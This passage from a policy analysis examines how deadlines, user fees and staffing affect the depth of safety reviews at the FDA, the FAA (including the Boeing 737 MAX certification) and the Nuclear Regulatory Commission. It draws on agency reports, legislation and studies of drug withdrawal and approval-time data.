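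The FDA audits these organisations, retrains them where it finds weaknesses and publishes results for those with at least five completed reviews. The draft agreement still lists ending routine re-review as an objective, more than 25 years after the programme began. As long as the FDA repeats the work, outside review saves little time, which may be one reason companies avoid it. But repeating the work guards against a shallow review by an organisation that depends on the manufacturer for business.

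The low numbers don't show that outside reviewers are less thorough. To find out whether they are, the FDA could have its own staff review a random sample of the same submissions without seeing the outside report, then publish how many serious problems each group missed.

### The next agreement

The FDA has published the draft agreement for October 2027 to September 2032 and held a public meeting about it on 5 August 2026, as the Federal Register (2026) announced. The agency plans to take comments until the end of the year and send the package to Congress in January, according to MedTech Dive.

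The draft keeps the decision goals for 510(k)s and premarket approvals. The total-time goal for 510(k)s goes back up to 128 days in fiscal 2028, then falls by four days a year to the current goal of 112. The actual average has stayed around 140 days, so the negotiators seem to have accepted that the current goal was unrealistic.

The largest change on paper concerns "De Novo" requests, which are for new kinds of device that have no equivalent on the market but do not need full premarket approval. The FDA would have to decide 90% of these requests within 150 FDA days, up from a basic goal of 70%. It already decides about 99% of them on time, so the tighter goal may have very little effect on the depth of review, even though the average review grew from 592 to 717 hours in fiscal 2025.

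The draft replaces the current agreement's specific hiring targets with a requirement for regular staffing reports, MedTech Dive notes. Mark Leahey, head of the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, said the group had hoped the FDA would have more premarket reviewers by now. Patient groups wanted more attention to safety after devices go on sale. The National Center for Health Research's *NCHR Public Comment on FDA Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA) VI* (2026) says the draft does not reflect the commitment to patient safety that FDA staff had expressed.

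At an earlier FDA meeting on the agreement, the centre's president, Diana Zuckerman, argued that fees for 510(k)s are too small to pay for a review that is both thorough and fast, so either the fees or the review times have to increase (*FDA Public Meeting on MDUFA VI*). This is plausible, but a longer deadline would help only if reviewers spent more hours on each device. An average 510(k) takes 104 hours, which is less than three weeks of one person's full-time work, spread over 75 FDA days.

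The European Union's device law sets no overall deadline for the notified bodies that certify devices, and manufacturers complain of long and unpredictable waits. In December 2025 the European Commission published a draft regulation that would set maximum times for stages of the bodies' assessments. The US record suggests that whether the clock stops while a manufacturer answers questions will matter as much as the number of days allowed. If it kept running, a notified body would have a reason to ask fewer questions.

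## Aircraft certification and reactor licensing

FDA reviewers have time goals and depend on industry fees, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two. Other US regulators combine deadlines and fees differently. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally charges nothing for certifying an American airliner and has no single deadline for its decision. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) bills reactor developers for each hour of review, and a 2025 executive order directed it to add firm deadlines.

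### What sets the pace for an airliner

Before airlines can carry passengers on a new model, the FAA has to approve its design by issuing a type certificate. The manufacturer applies early and agrees with the FAA on which safety rules apply and which analyses and tests will show that the design meets them. It then spends years building and flying the aircraft while the FAA checks the results. Unlike a drug review, an aircraft review runs alongside development, so the time from application to certificate reflects how long the manufacturer took more than how long the FAA spent on the review.

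General government revenue and taxes on air travel pay for the FAA's work. The agency collects no fee when one of its engineers asks for another test, though the test and the delay may cost the manufacturer a great deal. The manufacturer's own schedule creates most of the time pressure. Boeing and Airbus promise deliveries years ahead and plan their factories around those dates, so they want the FAA's answers in time for the next stage.

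US regulations limit the life of an application for a large aircraft to five years, unless the FAA agrees to a longer period at the start. When that period ends, the FAA neither approves nor refuses the design. The manufacturer can extend the application, but the design must then meet the safety rules in force on a date no more than five years before it is certified. For example, if the manufacturer applied in January 2020 and received the certificate in July 2026, the design would have to meet the rules as they stood in July 2021 or later. If the rules had barely changed since the application, the extension would add little work, but a major new rule could force a redesign. The applicant therefore bears the consequences of a delay, whereas a missed goal date for a drug also hurts the FDA.

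Congress has pushed the FAA to move faster in less direct ways. The FAA's 2018 reauthorization act required the agency to set objectives and track performance measures for certification, including fewer delays, shorter cycle times and full use of its power to delegate work to manufacturers. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Congress partly changed course with a 2020 law that barred the FAA from rewarding employees for meeting certification schedules or deadlines. The 2024 reauthorization act set deadlines for many FAA rules and reports, but no general time limit for certifying an airliner.

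The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) charges applicants for a large aircraft's type certificate a flat fee for each year the project stays open. Asking the manufacturer an extra question therefore brings EASA more money only if it delays the project into another year.

### Schedule pressure on the 737 MAX

The FAA's review of the first Boeing 737 MAX took five years and 110,000 hours of work by its engineers and test pilots, Daniel Elwell, then the agency's acting head, told the Senate in 2019. That is more than 50 times the hours the FDA spends on an average premarket approval application for a medical device. Yet the FAA certified an aircraft whose MCAS software could repeatedly push the nose down because of a single faulty sensor. The two crashes that followed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

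Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a 2019 panel of US and foreign regulators, found that the FAA had received fragmented and partly outdated information about the system. A longer review would have helped only if someone had used the extra time to examine MCAS as a whole.

The best-known account of the schedule pressure is the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote it, so it is partly political, but much of it is based on Boeing's and the FAA's own records. According to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020), the investigators found that Boeing made extensive efforts to cut costs and keep the programme on schedule because it was trying to catch up with the Airbus A320neo. For example,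 the trade site AirInsight reports that Boeing cut the hours set aside for testing cockpit systems. Rick Larsen, who chaired the aviation subcommittee, said senior managers had even put countdown clocks in conference rooms (WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*).

This pressure reached the safety review because Boeing employees did much of the checking. The FAA authorises some engineers employed by the manufacturer to approve tests and documents on its behalf. Boeing's unit for this work had roughly 1,500 people, and the FAA office overseeing it had a few dozen. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought that office had too few specialists. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the House Transportation Committee obtained, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they perceived undue pressure. The committee's investigators also found cases in which authorised employees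 had not told the FAA about possible safety problems.

FAA managers sometimes overruled their own experts. On the MAX, FAA engineers wanted Boeing to protect the rudder cables better against fragments from a burst engine. Their managers accepted Boeing's design, partly because a change seemed impractical so late in the programme. Boeing had already designed the aircraft and was preparing to build it in large numbers, which made any change expensive. Drug reviewers have a similar problem with questions that come up in the eleventh month of a review, but no official deadline was involved in the MAX decision.

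An expert committee appointed by the Transportation Department was less critical of the FAA. In January 2020 it judged the certification system effective and concluded that treating the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would not necessarily have made it safer. Tight schedules are normal in aircraft development, and most of the aircraft are very safe. The MAX case therefore can't show how much of the failure was due to time pressure. It is better evidence that time pressure persists even after the regulator's deadline is removed, especially when the manufacturer's employees do much of the review.

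### The cutoff of December 2022

The 2020 law also prohibited the FAA from certifying any airliner without a modern crew-alerting system after 27 December 2022, a deadline that applied to aircraft still under review. These systems sort problems into warnings, cautions and advisories and help pilots decide which to handle first. Most modern airliners have one, but the 737 uses an older arrangement of lights and sounds. In both crashes, one bad sensor set off several alerts at once.

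Boeing had two unfinished versions of the MAX, the small MAX 7 and the large MAX 10. If the FAA did not certify them in time, the company would have to redesign their cockpits or persuade Congress to change the law. In July 2022 Boeing's chief executive, David Calhoun, said the company might cancel the MAX 10. Boeing argued that pilots who move between versions of the 737 are safer if the cockpits match. Relatives of crash victims and the union representing American Airlines' pilots opposed an exemption.

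The FAA let the 27 December cutoff pass. It faced no penalty, though it must have known that finishing late could cost Boeing billions of dollars. Two days later, President Biden signed a spending law that exempted aircraft whose applications predated the 2020 act. In exchange, Congress required two safety changes to the whole MAX fleet: a better check on the angle-of-attack sensors, whose false readings had triggered MCAS, and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. EASA had already pressed Boeing for an additional source of angle-of-attack data. It asked for more than the FAA had even though it charges applicants fees, but one case is little evidence of how fees affect reviews.

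The FAA certified neither aircraft until more than three and a half years after the cutoff. It approved the MAX 7 in August 2026 (Werner, 2026, *Boeing's Smallest 737 Max Variant Finally Achieves FAA Certification*) and the MAX 10 on 20 October. The MAX 10 programme included nearly 1,000 test flights (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). The deadlines for the two safety changes run from the MAX 10's approval. Newly certificated 737s must have the changes from October 2027 and existing MAX aircraft by October 2029. The first MAX 10 should go to the Canadian airline WestJet in 2027 (Werner, 2026, *FAA Finally Certifies Boeing 737 Max 10 For Commercial Delivery*).

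The extra years mattered because it emerged in 2023 that the MAX's engine anti-ice system could overheat and damage the engine inlets in some conditions. Boeing asked for an exemption so that the FAA could certify the MAX 7 anyway, then withdrew the request in January 2024 and worked on a redesign. If the FAA had approved the aircraft by December 2022, airlines might have been flying it with the fault, as they already were with earlier versions of the MAX.

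The reviewer faced no penalty for lateness, so, as expected, the cutoff did not produce a hasty approval. But it threatened the applicant so seriously that Congress relented. The next manufacturer facing such a date may reasonably expect the same treatment.

### Paying for reactor reviews by the hour

The NRC bills reactor applicants for staff time by the hour, plus the cost of outside contractors. *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) sets the ordinary hourly rate at $337 and the rate for developers of advanced reactors at $154. If reviewers spend another 1,000 hours on a safety question, the applicant pays $337,000 more at the ordinary rate or $154,000 more at the advanced reactor rate.

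Billing applicants for more hours of review doesn't give the NRC a bigger budget that year. Congress sets the budget, and the law requires the NRC to recover nearly all of it from industry, apart from some excluded activities. For fiscal 2026 it had to collect $818.8 million, of which it expected $188.2 million from service fees, mostly hourly charges, and the rest from annual fees on companies that already hold licences. If reviewers bill an extra $1 million, the NRC needs $1 million less in annual fees. Hourly charges can still look like a reason to review slowly, and President Trump made that accusation in May 2025. *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, or Executive Order 14300, describes "prolonged timelines that maximize fees while throttling nuclear power development".

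A more modest version of the complaint about hourly billing is reasonable. Billing by the hour gives the NRC no financial reason to stop asking questions, and a heavy workload may help it argue for a larger budget later. The hourly rate can also rise when staff leave, because overhead is spread across fewer people. This is the main reason the rate rose from $318 to $337 this year.

How much the bill matters to the applicant depends on the project. The two newest US reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, cost more than $30 billion to build, so a $30 million review would add about 0.1%. A start-up with a small reactor and little revenue has much more reason to contest each question.

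### Capping the bill

The executive order called for fixed deadlines, enforced by caps on the hourly fees the NRC can recover. The NRC finished the caps first, and they took effect on 1 October 2026. It has published maximum amounts for each kind of application. Advanced reactors have lower maximums because of their lower hourly rate, and comparing the two amounts shows how many hours of review the NRC has in mind. For a combined licence, which allows a company to build and then operate a reactor, the calculation is

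($30,145,000 − $14,590,000) / ($337 − $154) = 85,000 hours,

which leaves $1.5 million for contractors. The same method gives the other figures in the last column.

| Application | Cap at ordinary rate | Cap for advanced reactors | Implied staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design certification, nothing approved before | $33.6 million | $17.0 million | 90,700 |
| Combined licence, nothing approved before | $30.1 million | $14.6 million | 85,000 |
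| Combined licence, site and design already approved | $15.0 million | $7.7 million | 40,000 |
| Construction permit | $18.3 million | $10.0 million | 45,500 |
| Operating licence | $21.7 million | $10.7 million | 60,000 |

These allowances are generous by the standards of drug or device review. But whenever it can, the NRC sets a lower cap for an individual application just after accepting it, before reviewers have worked through the difficult parts.

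Reviewers can keep working past the cap, but the NRC cannot bill the applicant for the extra hours or pass the cost on to other licence holders. Taxpayers would presumably cover it. The cap rises only for "applicant failure", meaning something that a diligent applicant could reasonably have controlled, that the NRC did not cause, and that adds substantial delay or work. An explicit request to pause the review is one example.

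Suppose that after 70,000 hours reviewers find that nobody has tested a new coolant at the temperatures it would reach in an accident. The NRC can raise the cap only if a diligent company would have run the test. A device reviewer at the FDA can stop the clock by sending a deficiency letter, whoever is to blame. The nuclear rule is therefore harder on reviewers when a problem was unforeseeable, which is probably most common in new kinds of reactor.

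Some companies and other commenters warned the NRC that fee caps would make staff reluctant to do work that might exceed them, and that applicants could delay once their fees were capped. The NRC rejected both objections. It expects the caps to make staff identify the most important safety issues early, and applicants to cooperate so that they aren't found at fault. That seems plausible for routine applications. But on a difficult one, a manager approaching the cap would have to justify work the NRC couldn't bill for, on a question that might turn out not to matter.

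Other commenters complained that some of the caps were too high. The NRC based them on past reviews, left out unusual cases such as those with a careless applicant, and allowed for some expected gains in efficiency. It plans to lower them as efficiency improves further. Whether the caps affect the depth of reviews will therefore depend on how closely future caps match the hours reviewers need. The caps have been in force for only two months, which is too short a time to tell.

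### The 18-month limit

The executive order set a maximum of 18 months for a final decision on building and operating a new reactor, and one year for a final decision on continuing to operate an existing one. Both periods start at the first required step in the process. The NRC may pause them only for applicant failure, but the rules must give a reasonably diligent applicant enough time to succeed.

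So far the NRC has adopted a softer version. According to its schedule page, since May 2025 it has aimed to issue the final safety evaluation within 18 months for new reactors and 12 months for licence renewals. This period starts only after the agency accepts the application and ends before the final decision. If the evaluation is late enough, the NRC must report the delay to Congress.

The order gave the NRC until 23 November 2026 to finish its new rules. In March, officials said they were on target, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). At the start of December, however, the NRC still listed the fixed deadlines as part of a future rule. Once they take effect, it intends to stop billing at the deadline even if the applicant has not reached the fee cap.

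An 18-month review can be thorough if enough staff work on it. The NRC assumes that an employee spends 1,481 hours a year on direct work, so 85,000 hours would occupy about 38 people for 18 months, or 19 people for three years. Finding 38 people is difficult because the NRC expected to have about 121 fewer full-time staff for direct work in fiscal 2026, mostly because of resignations. Those staff would have provided roughly 179,000 hours, enough for two combined-licence reviews from scratch. The real loss is somewhat smaller, since some of the drop reflects a change in how the agency counts international work.

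### How quickly the NRC now works

Reactor reviews have become faster. In May 2025 the NRC approved a 77-megawatt reactor design from NuScale, an American developer, about 22 months after accepting the application. In December 2025 it finished the safety evaluation for a construction permit for TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming in about 18 months, instead of the 27 originally planned. The NRC says it has completed recent reviews of new reactors ahead of schedule and under budget.

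These results are encouraging but limited evidence that the old schedules contained a lot of waiting. Reviewers already knew much of the technology in NuScale's second design from its smaller first one, whose safety evaluation took about 41 months. TerraPower's evaluation covered permission to build, and the company needs a separate operating licence before it can run the reactor. Both reviews also began before the executive order and finished before the fee caps. The NRC says it was under budget, meaning that it used fewer resources than it had estimated, but this could reflect either efficiency or less examination.

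Several of the new rules save time, but they affect the depth of review differently. Under one, formal hearings on objections to a licence will start soon after the NRC agrees to hear an objection, instead of waiting for staff to finish the technical review. Most hearings should take about a year and the simplest about six months, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). Holding hearings during the technical review could save months without shortening the engineers' analysis, although some staff may have to work on both.

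A second rule makes it easier for the NRC to rely on earlier approvals of demonstration reactors by the Department of Energy or the Department of War. This avoids repeating good work, but the depth of the whole review depends on how thoroughly the first department reviewed the reactor. The executive order would restrict the NRC's review to new risks from the reactor's commercial use, which would leave it little room to correct an earlier mistake.

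The change most likely to reduce the depth of review affects the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent expert group that reviews reactor safety for the NRC. In November 2026 the agency announced a rule focusing the committee on new designs and other significant safety issues, partly to help meet the order's timelines (Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026)). The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supports the change. Focusing scarce expertise on novel reactors makes sense, but someone has to decide in advance which issues are significant, and an independent committee is useful partly because it can notice significant issues that the staff considered routine.

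### The wider argument about speed

Supporters of faster licensing point to the harm from having too few reactors. The White House notes that since 1978 the NRC has authorised only two reactors that went on to operate commercially, and argues that other energy sources also carry risks, such as pollution. Like the similar argument about delayed drugs, this is a serious one, because coal plants harm people and a review that delays a safe reactor can prolong their use. The small number of reactors is weaker evidence against the licensing process, because high construction costs and low demand also stopped utilities from building. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, argues more narrowly that the fee caps create accountability inside the agency and lower barriers to new technology (NRC (2026)).

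The case against a fixed limit is strongest for first-of-a-kind designs. A reviewer can judge another conventional reactor against decades of operating experience, but a new coolant or fuel may raise questions that only an experiment can answer. The order requires a decision within 18 months for reactors "of any type" and encourages shorter limits for some, but it does not provide for longer ones when the technology is unfamiliar. The NRC could refuse a licence if it ran out of time, but that would be hard to defend after an order that blames it for excessive caution.

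## User fees as money for reviewers

A reactor developer pays for each hour of its own review, while drug companies pay into a common pool that helps fund the FDA's whole drug review programme. Spending another 1,000 hours on one drug application therefore doesn't increase the applicant's fees or the agency's income. Supporters argue that the fees let the FDA decide faster without examining less, because the money pays for more reviewers.

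### How the FDA sets the fees

Each year the FDA uses a formula set by law to calculate how much it should collect. For fiscal 2026 it started from $1.434 billion, then added $72 million for inflation and about $50 million for hiring and other commitments in the current agreement. The resulting target was $1.556 billion, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). The agency can add more when it expects a lasting rise in workload, but it decided not to for 2026.

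A fifth of the target comes from application fees and the rest from annual "programme fees" on drugs already on sale. The FDA set the application fee at about $4.68 million by dividing $311 million by 66.5, the average number of full-fee applications it had received per year over a decade. This average can be a poor forecast. From fiscal 2022 to 2024, the FDA received the equivalent of only 45 to 53 full-fee applications a year.

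The current rates took effect on 1 October 2026, according to FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*.

| Fee | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Application that needs clinical data | $4,682,003 | $4,600,753 |
| Application that does not | $2,341,002 | $2,300,376 |
| Annual programme fee per product | $442,213 | $416,857 |

Each strength of a drug counts as a separate product, up to five per approved application, so a company that sells a tablet in five strengths pays about $2.1 million a year for it. Drugs for rare diseases are exempt from the application fee, and a small business can ask the FDA to waive the fee for its first application.

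A company that resubmits a refused drug generally pays no second fee, so the FDA has to cover the extra review cycle from the pool of fees. Approving more drugs doesn't raise the agency's fee revenue target either. It spreads the same total over more products, so each company pays a little less.

### Public money and the share from fees

To enforce the industry's condition that fees add to public funds rather than replace them, the law requires the FDA to spend a minimum amount of public money on drug review before it can use the fees. The minimum is what the agency spent in fiscal 1997, $148 million, adjusted for consumer prices. In fiscal 2025 the minimum was $288 million and the FDA spent $399 million, according to its *Financial Report to Congress*. Congress must also keep the FDA's overall public budget above its inflation-adjusted 1997 level.

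The table combines these figures with earlier ones from GAO's *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times* (2002).

| Fiscal year | Spending from fees | Spending from public funds | Share from fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | $9 million | $127 million | 7% |
| 1997 | $84 million | $148 million | 36% |
| 2001 | $161 million | $163 million | 50% |
| 2025 | $1,360 million | $399 million | 77% |

Adjusted for inflation by the law's measure, public spending on drug review grew by about 39% between 1997 and 2025, while spending from fees grew more than eightfold. The 39% slightly overstates the growth in public spending, because the 2025 figure includes some costs, such as building upkeep, that the FDA could pay from fees until October 2023.

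BIO (2026) says that the fees add to public money rather than replace it. The law guarantees less than that, since in fiscal 2025 the FDA could have spent $111 million less of public money on drug review and still met the legal minimum. The rule also isn't evidence of what Congress would have provided without the fees. But Congress was slow to fund faster reviews before 1992, so most of the fee money probably was additional, at least in the early years.

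### What the fees could not buy at first

For the first ten years, the FDA could spend the fees on reviewing drugs but not on monitoring their safety after approval. This was an odd restriction for a programme meant to bring drugs to patients sooner, because trials with a few thousand patients miss rare side effects and Americans were increasingly the first to take new drugs. Of the new drugs approved in the United States from 1996 to 1998, 49% went on sale there before anywhere else.

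The 2002 renewal let the FDA use fees for safety monitoring during a drug's first two years on the market, or three years if the drug needed more than ordinary labelling. The agency planned to spend $71 million over five years and hire 100 people. It reasoned that most side effects come to light in the first two or three years, though Vioxx, approved in 1999, stayed on sale for five years. Congress removed the time limits in 2007.

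Fees now pay for analysing reports of side effects and for enforcing requirements for post-approval studies. They still can't pay for checking advertisements once a drug is on sale, or for most factory inspections unrelated to an application, according to FDA's *Five-Year Financial Plan*.

Permission to spend money on follow-up has not ensured that it happens. Hilzenrath (2026) reports in *The FDA requires follow-up studies for drugs and devices* that hundreds of the studies the FDA required after approving drugs and devices are behind schedule. These delays weaken the case for leaving doubtful questions until after approval when a review runs short of time.

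### From money to examination

The argument that fees deepen review depends on the FDA spending the money on larger teams, which can examine more of each application in a day. BIO adds that the fees do not change safety standards or compel the FDA to take shortcuts.

Using fees to pay for more reviewers could fail even if nobody lowers review standards. The FDA might take the new reviewers from other important work, or give them duties besides examining applications. It might also lose experienced staff as fast as it recruits new ones.

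The evidence that more staff speed up reviews is fairly good. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) found the same pattern whether the money came from Congress or from industry. So the fees seem to have worked mainly by paying for staff, and taxes could have done the same. This doesn't settle whether the companies also gained influence through the negotiations.

### Where the extra staff came from

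In their first decade, user fees paid for a large increase in reviewers, but the FDA as a whole didn't grow. GAO measures staffing in full-time equivalents, or years of paid staff time.

| FDA staff | Fiscal 1992 | Fiscal 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Drug and biologic review | 1,277 | 2,346 |
| Everything else | 7,736 | 6,571 |
| Total | 9,013 | 8,917 |

The programmes that shrank included food safety and medical devices. The FDA inspected fewer device manufacturers and stopped routinely inspecting those that made lower-risk products. It may therefore have inspected a heart valve factory less thoroughly because it was reviewing a new heart drug in more depth.

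The rule protecting public money left the FDA with less to spend on its other work. If the agency spent too little of its own budget on drug review, it would lose the right to use the fees and have to lay off reviewers. It couldn't calculate its exact spending until the year ended, so it exceeded the minimum to be safe, by a total of about $107 million over nine years. In 2002 Congress allowed it to fall slightly short of the minimum, though larger shortfalls would reduce later fees.

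Pay rises were a bigger problem, because between 1994 and 2001 the FDA had to find about $250 million for mandatory raises that Congress hadn't funded. Without user fees, the agency would still have had to make cuts, but drug review would have shared in them. The FDA still warns in its financial plan that when its public budget doesn't keep up with costs, it may reduce other activities to meet the minimum spending on drug review.

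### What the new reviewers did

Some of the added capacity went into advising companies before they applied. The 1997 agreement set deadlines for holding meetings, writing up the minutes and answering questions about trial designs. A typical meeting during clinical testing involved 17 reviewers from six disciplines. FDA reviewers estimated that a comprehensive meeting took 125 to 545 hours of staff time, including preparation.

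In fiscal 2001 the FDA scheduled 1,361 meetings and reviewed 101 new applications. If each meeting had taken 125 hours, the meetings would have occupied about 106 reviewers full time, assuming 200 eight-hour days a year. The true figure may be lower because many meetings were narrower in scope. But the work was substantial for a programme that had added about 1,000 people, and most reviewers KPMG consultants interviewed called the meeting goals burdensome.

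The imbalance has grown since then. In fiscal 2024 the FDA's drug centre handled 4,028 industry meetings, including those it answered only in writing, and 115 original applications. These meetings can improve a later review. If the FDA persuades a company to run a longer trial, for example, reviewers will have better evidence. But the meetings also take time away from checking the results of other trials.

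Staffing has grown faster than the number of applications. The FDA had roughly 23 staff-years in the programme for each new application in fiscal 2001 and 39 in fiscal 2024. This supports the argument for fees only weakly, because the same staff also oversee thousands of experimental drugs and monitor approved ones. The average hours spent examining an application, which the FDA publishes for devices, would be a better measure.

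### Turnover and training

New money also has less effect if experienced reviewers leave. GAO compared annual departure rates from 1998 to 2000 with those at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency.

| Occupation | FDA | NIH | All federal agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical officers | 10.5% | 4.7% | 9.0% |
| Pharmacologists | 9.6% | 3.7% | 7.4% |
| Mathematical statisticians | 14.1% | 3.7% | 7.3% |

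Losing statisticians seems most worrying for inspection depth, since they rerun the companies' analyses. If 14.1% leave each year and the FDA replaces them all, about 26% of its statisticians will have worked there for less than two years. At the NIH's rate of departures, 7% would. New FDA staff took about two years to become productive, so a fully staffed office could have considerably less capacity than if all its staff were experienced.

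FDA officials blamed the turnover on heavy workloads and higher salaries at companies. But GAO didn't have comparable departure rates from before the fees, so it couldn't show that the fee programme had made turnover worse. The fee money also helped a little with retention, because the FDA used it to raise pay for about 250 reviewers.

GAO's evidence on training is more mixed than its summary suggests. The FDA encouraged reviewers to spend about 20 days a year on training and professional development. Reviewers in the drug centre averaged 19 days in fiscal 2000 and 2001, but those in the biologics centre averaged only 12. In a 2000 survey, 27% of companies said reviewers' lack of expertise was delaying approvals, up from 17% in 1995.

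### How much faster approvals became

Approval times were already falling before 1992, by 1.7% a year as Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues estimated in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* (2004). If that trend had continued, the average would have fallen from 24.2 months in 1991 to 20.4 in 2002. It actually fell to 14.2 months, so they attribute 6.2 of the ten months saved, or a little under two-thirds, to the user-fee acts.

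Most of the effect came between 1992 and 1997, before the agreement that shortened the standard deadline to ten months. This fits the view that staff mattered more than tighter deadlines, because the first agreement brought the first round of hiring. In the second period, fee income was about $57 million below the FDA's estimates while reviewers' workload grew. But the first agreement also introduced deadlines, and the FDA may have removed the easiest delays first.

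Progress in speeding up approval of the newest drugs partly reversed. The median approval time for standard new molecular entities rose from about 13 months in 1998 to about 20 in 2001, as more applications went through several review cycles. GAO found that the share of standard applications approved in the first cycle fell from 54% to 37% over the same period. The FDA still met its goal when it sent a drug back for another cycle. That may have protected the depth of review, but it also meant faster decisions didn't always bring faster access.

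First-cycle approval is much more common now. Of the applications filed in fiscal 2024, the FDA approved 68% of standard and 76% of priority ones in the first cycle, according to its preliminary figures. Better applications, more advice before filing and less demanding reviews could each produce such an increase, so the rate can't show whether reviews have become deeper or shallower.

### Drug safety before and after 1992

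If the fees had made reviews shallower, more unsafe drugs should have reached patients. GAO counted the new molecular entities that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. The table shows GAO's figures by year of approval, some calculated from its published percentages.

| Approved | New drugs | Safety withdrawals | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985–1988 | 91 | 4 | 4.4% |
| 1989–1992 | 102 | 2 | 2.0% |
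| 1993–1996 | 128 | 2 | 1.6% |
| 1997–2000 | 131 | 7 | 5.3% |

GAO stressed that the withdrawal rate rose from 1.6% in 1993–1996 to 5.3% in 1997–2000, and the FDA objected that the numbers were too small. The FDA had the stronger argument. If the risk had stayed the same throughout, there would still be about a 9% chance of at least seven of the nine withdrawals falling in the later four years. The rate had also been almost as high as 5.3% in 1985–1988, before there were any fees. It rose only from 3.1% in the eight years before the Act to 3.5% in the eight years after.

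The 1997 renewal can't explain most of the jump either. The FDA approved five of the seven withdrawn drugs in 1997, but companies had submitted them under the first agreement. One of them, the painkiller Duract, took almost 28 months to approve.

But GAO's count also leaves out some later harm. Drugs approved in 2000 had been on sale for less than two years when GAO finished counting, and Vioxx was still on the market. Withdrawals also depend on what other treatments are available. The diabetes drug Rezulin stayed on sale despite deaths from liver failure until the FDA had approved safer drugs with similar benefits.

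In *Industry Funding of the FDA* (2005), Berndt and colleagues found no significant rise in safety withdrawals after user fees began. The Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development, a university group partly funded by industry, reported the same year that withdrawals were not linked to faster approval. These results are evidence against a large increase in dangerous approvals, but there were too few withdrawals to rule out a moderate one.

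Studies of side-effect reports draw on many more events, but they disagree, which is a reason for caution about their results. Henry Grabowski and Richard Wang, in *Do Faster Food and Drug Administration Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?* (2008), found no significant link between faster reviews and serious side effects after adjusting for other differences between drugs. Mary Olson, in *The Risk We Bear* (2008), found that drugs with faster reviews had more reports of serious reactions. Doctors report more problems when a drug is new, widely used or already in the news, so each study's result depends heavily on how well it adjusts for these factors.

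Frank, Himmelstein and colleagues (2014) used a broader measure in *Era of Faster FDA Drug Approval*. They followed 748 drugs approved between 1975 and 2009. During up to 16 years of follow-up, 26.7% of the drugs approved after the Act received a new black-box warning or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 21.2% of those approved before it.

The increase is large enough to matter, and the study avoids the problem that older drugs have had more time to show harm. Frank and colleagues acknowledge that they could not establish what caused the increase. The FDA became better at finding dangers in approved drugs, partly with money from the fees. Better monitoring produces more warnings even if the drugs are no more dangerous, so some of the increase could reflect a benefit of the fee programme.

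### What faster approval was worth

Even if faster reviews let through a few more bad drugs, patients might gain more from getting good ones sooner than they lose from the bad ones. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) tried to compare the gains and harms in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*. They estimated that the user-fee acts produced $14 billion to $31 billion in benefits for patients and companies, which they converted into 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Their upper estimate of the harm from drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons was 56,000 years of life.

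The years of life gained come from dividing the economic benefit by $100,000, a conventional value for a year of life, not from counting patients who survived because a drug arrived early. The benefit includes $7 billion to $11 billion for the companies. Counting only the $7 billion to $20 billion that went to consumers gives 70,000 to 200,000 years, which still exceeds the estimated harm.

The estimate of harm is deliberately high in one respect, because it includes harm from withdrawn drugs that the FDA might have approved even without the user-fee acts. But it leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on sale with inadequate warnings, which the near-deadline studies suggest is the more common problem. The conclusion that faster approval did more good than harm seems likely to be right, though the ratio is very uncertain. A net benefit doesn't show that reviews stayed as deep, since shallower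 reviews can be worthwhile if they bring enough good drugs to patients early.

### Separating fees from deadlines

None of these before-and-after studies can isolate the effect of the fees, because the fees and the deadlines began at the same time. Suppose extra reviewers cut the share of drugs that companies later withdraw from 3% to 2%, while deadline pressure pushes it back up to 3%. A comparison of the two periods would show no change, even though both policies affected safety.

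According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, about 70% of new medicines now win approval first in the United States, a reversal of the old drug lag. American reviewers therefore have less experience from other countries to rely on, and American patients are more likely to be the first to suffer a rare side effect. For this reason, a drug approved in 2000 might have a worse safety record than one approved in 1985 even if the FDA examined both equally well.

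A better test would change either staffing or deadlines while keeping the other the same. Carpenter and colleagues' staffing study partly does this for review speed. The recent loss of FDA staff comes closer to such a test for inspection depth, because many employees left while the agency's fee income and review goals stayed in place.

### Staff losses since 2025

The layoffs cut nearly 20% of the FDA's workforce, according to Crosscheck's *Did Trump Cut Funding to the FDA?* (2026). The agency still had over 1,000 open jobs in November 2026, Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*. Drug fee collections rose from $1.381 billion in fiscal 2024 to $1.458 billion in fiscal 2025, so the shortage on the drug side wasn't due to a lack of fee money.

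The FDA had that money but could not hire enough staff. In fiscal 2025 it hired 24 of the 82 people it had planned to hire for new work under the current agreement. It also created four drug reviewer posts to handle a growing workload and filled one by the end of the year. Unspent fees grew from $297 million to $414 million, and the agency expected them to reach about $600 million by September 2026.

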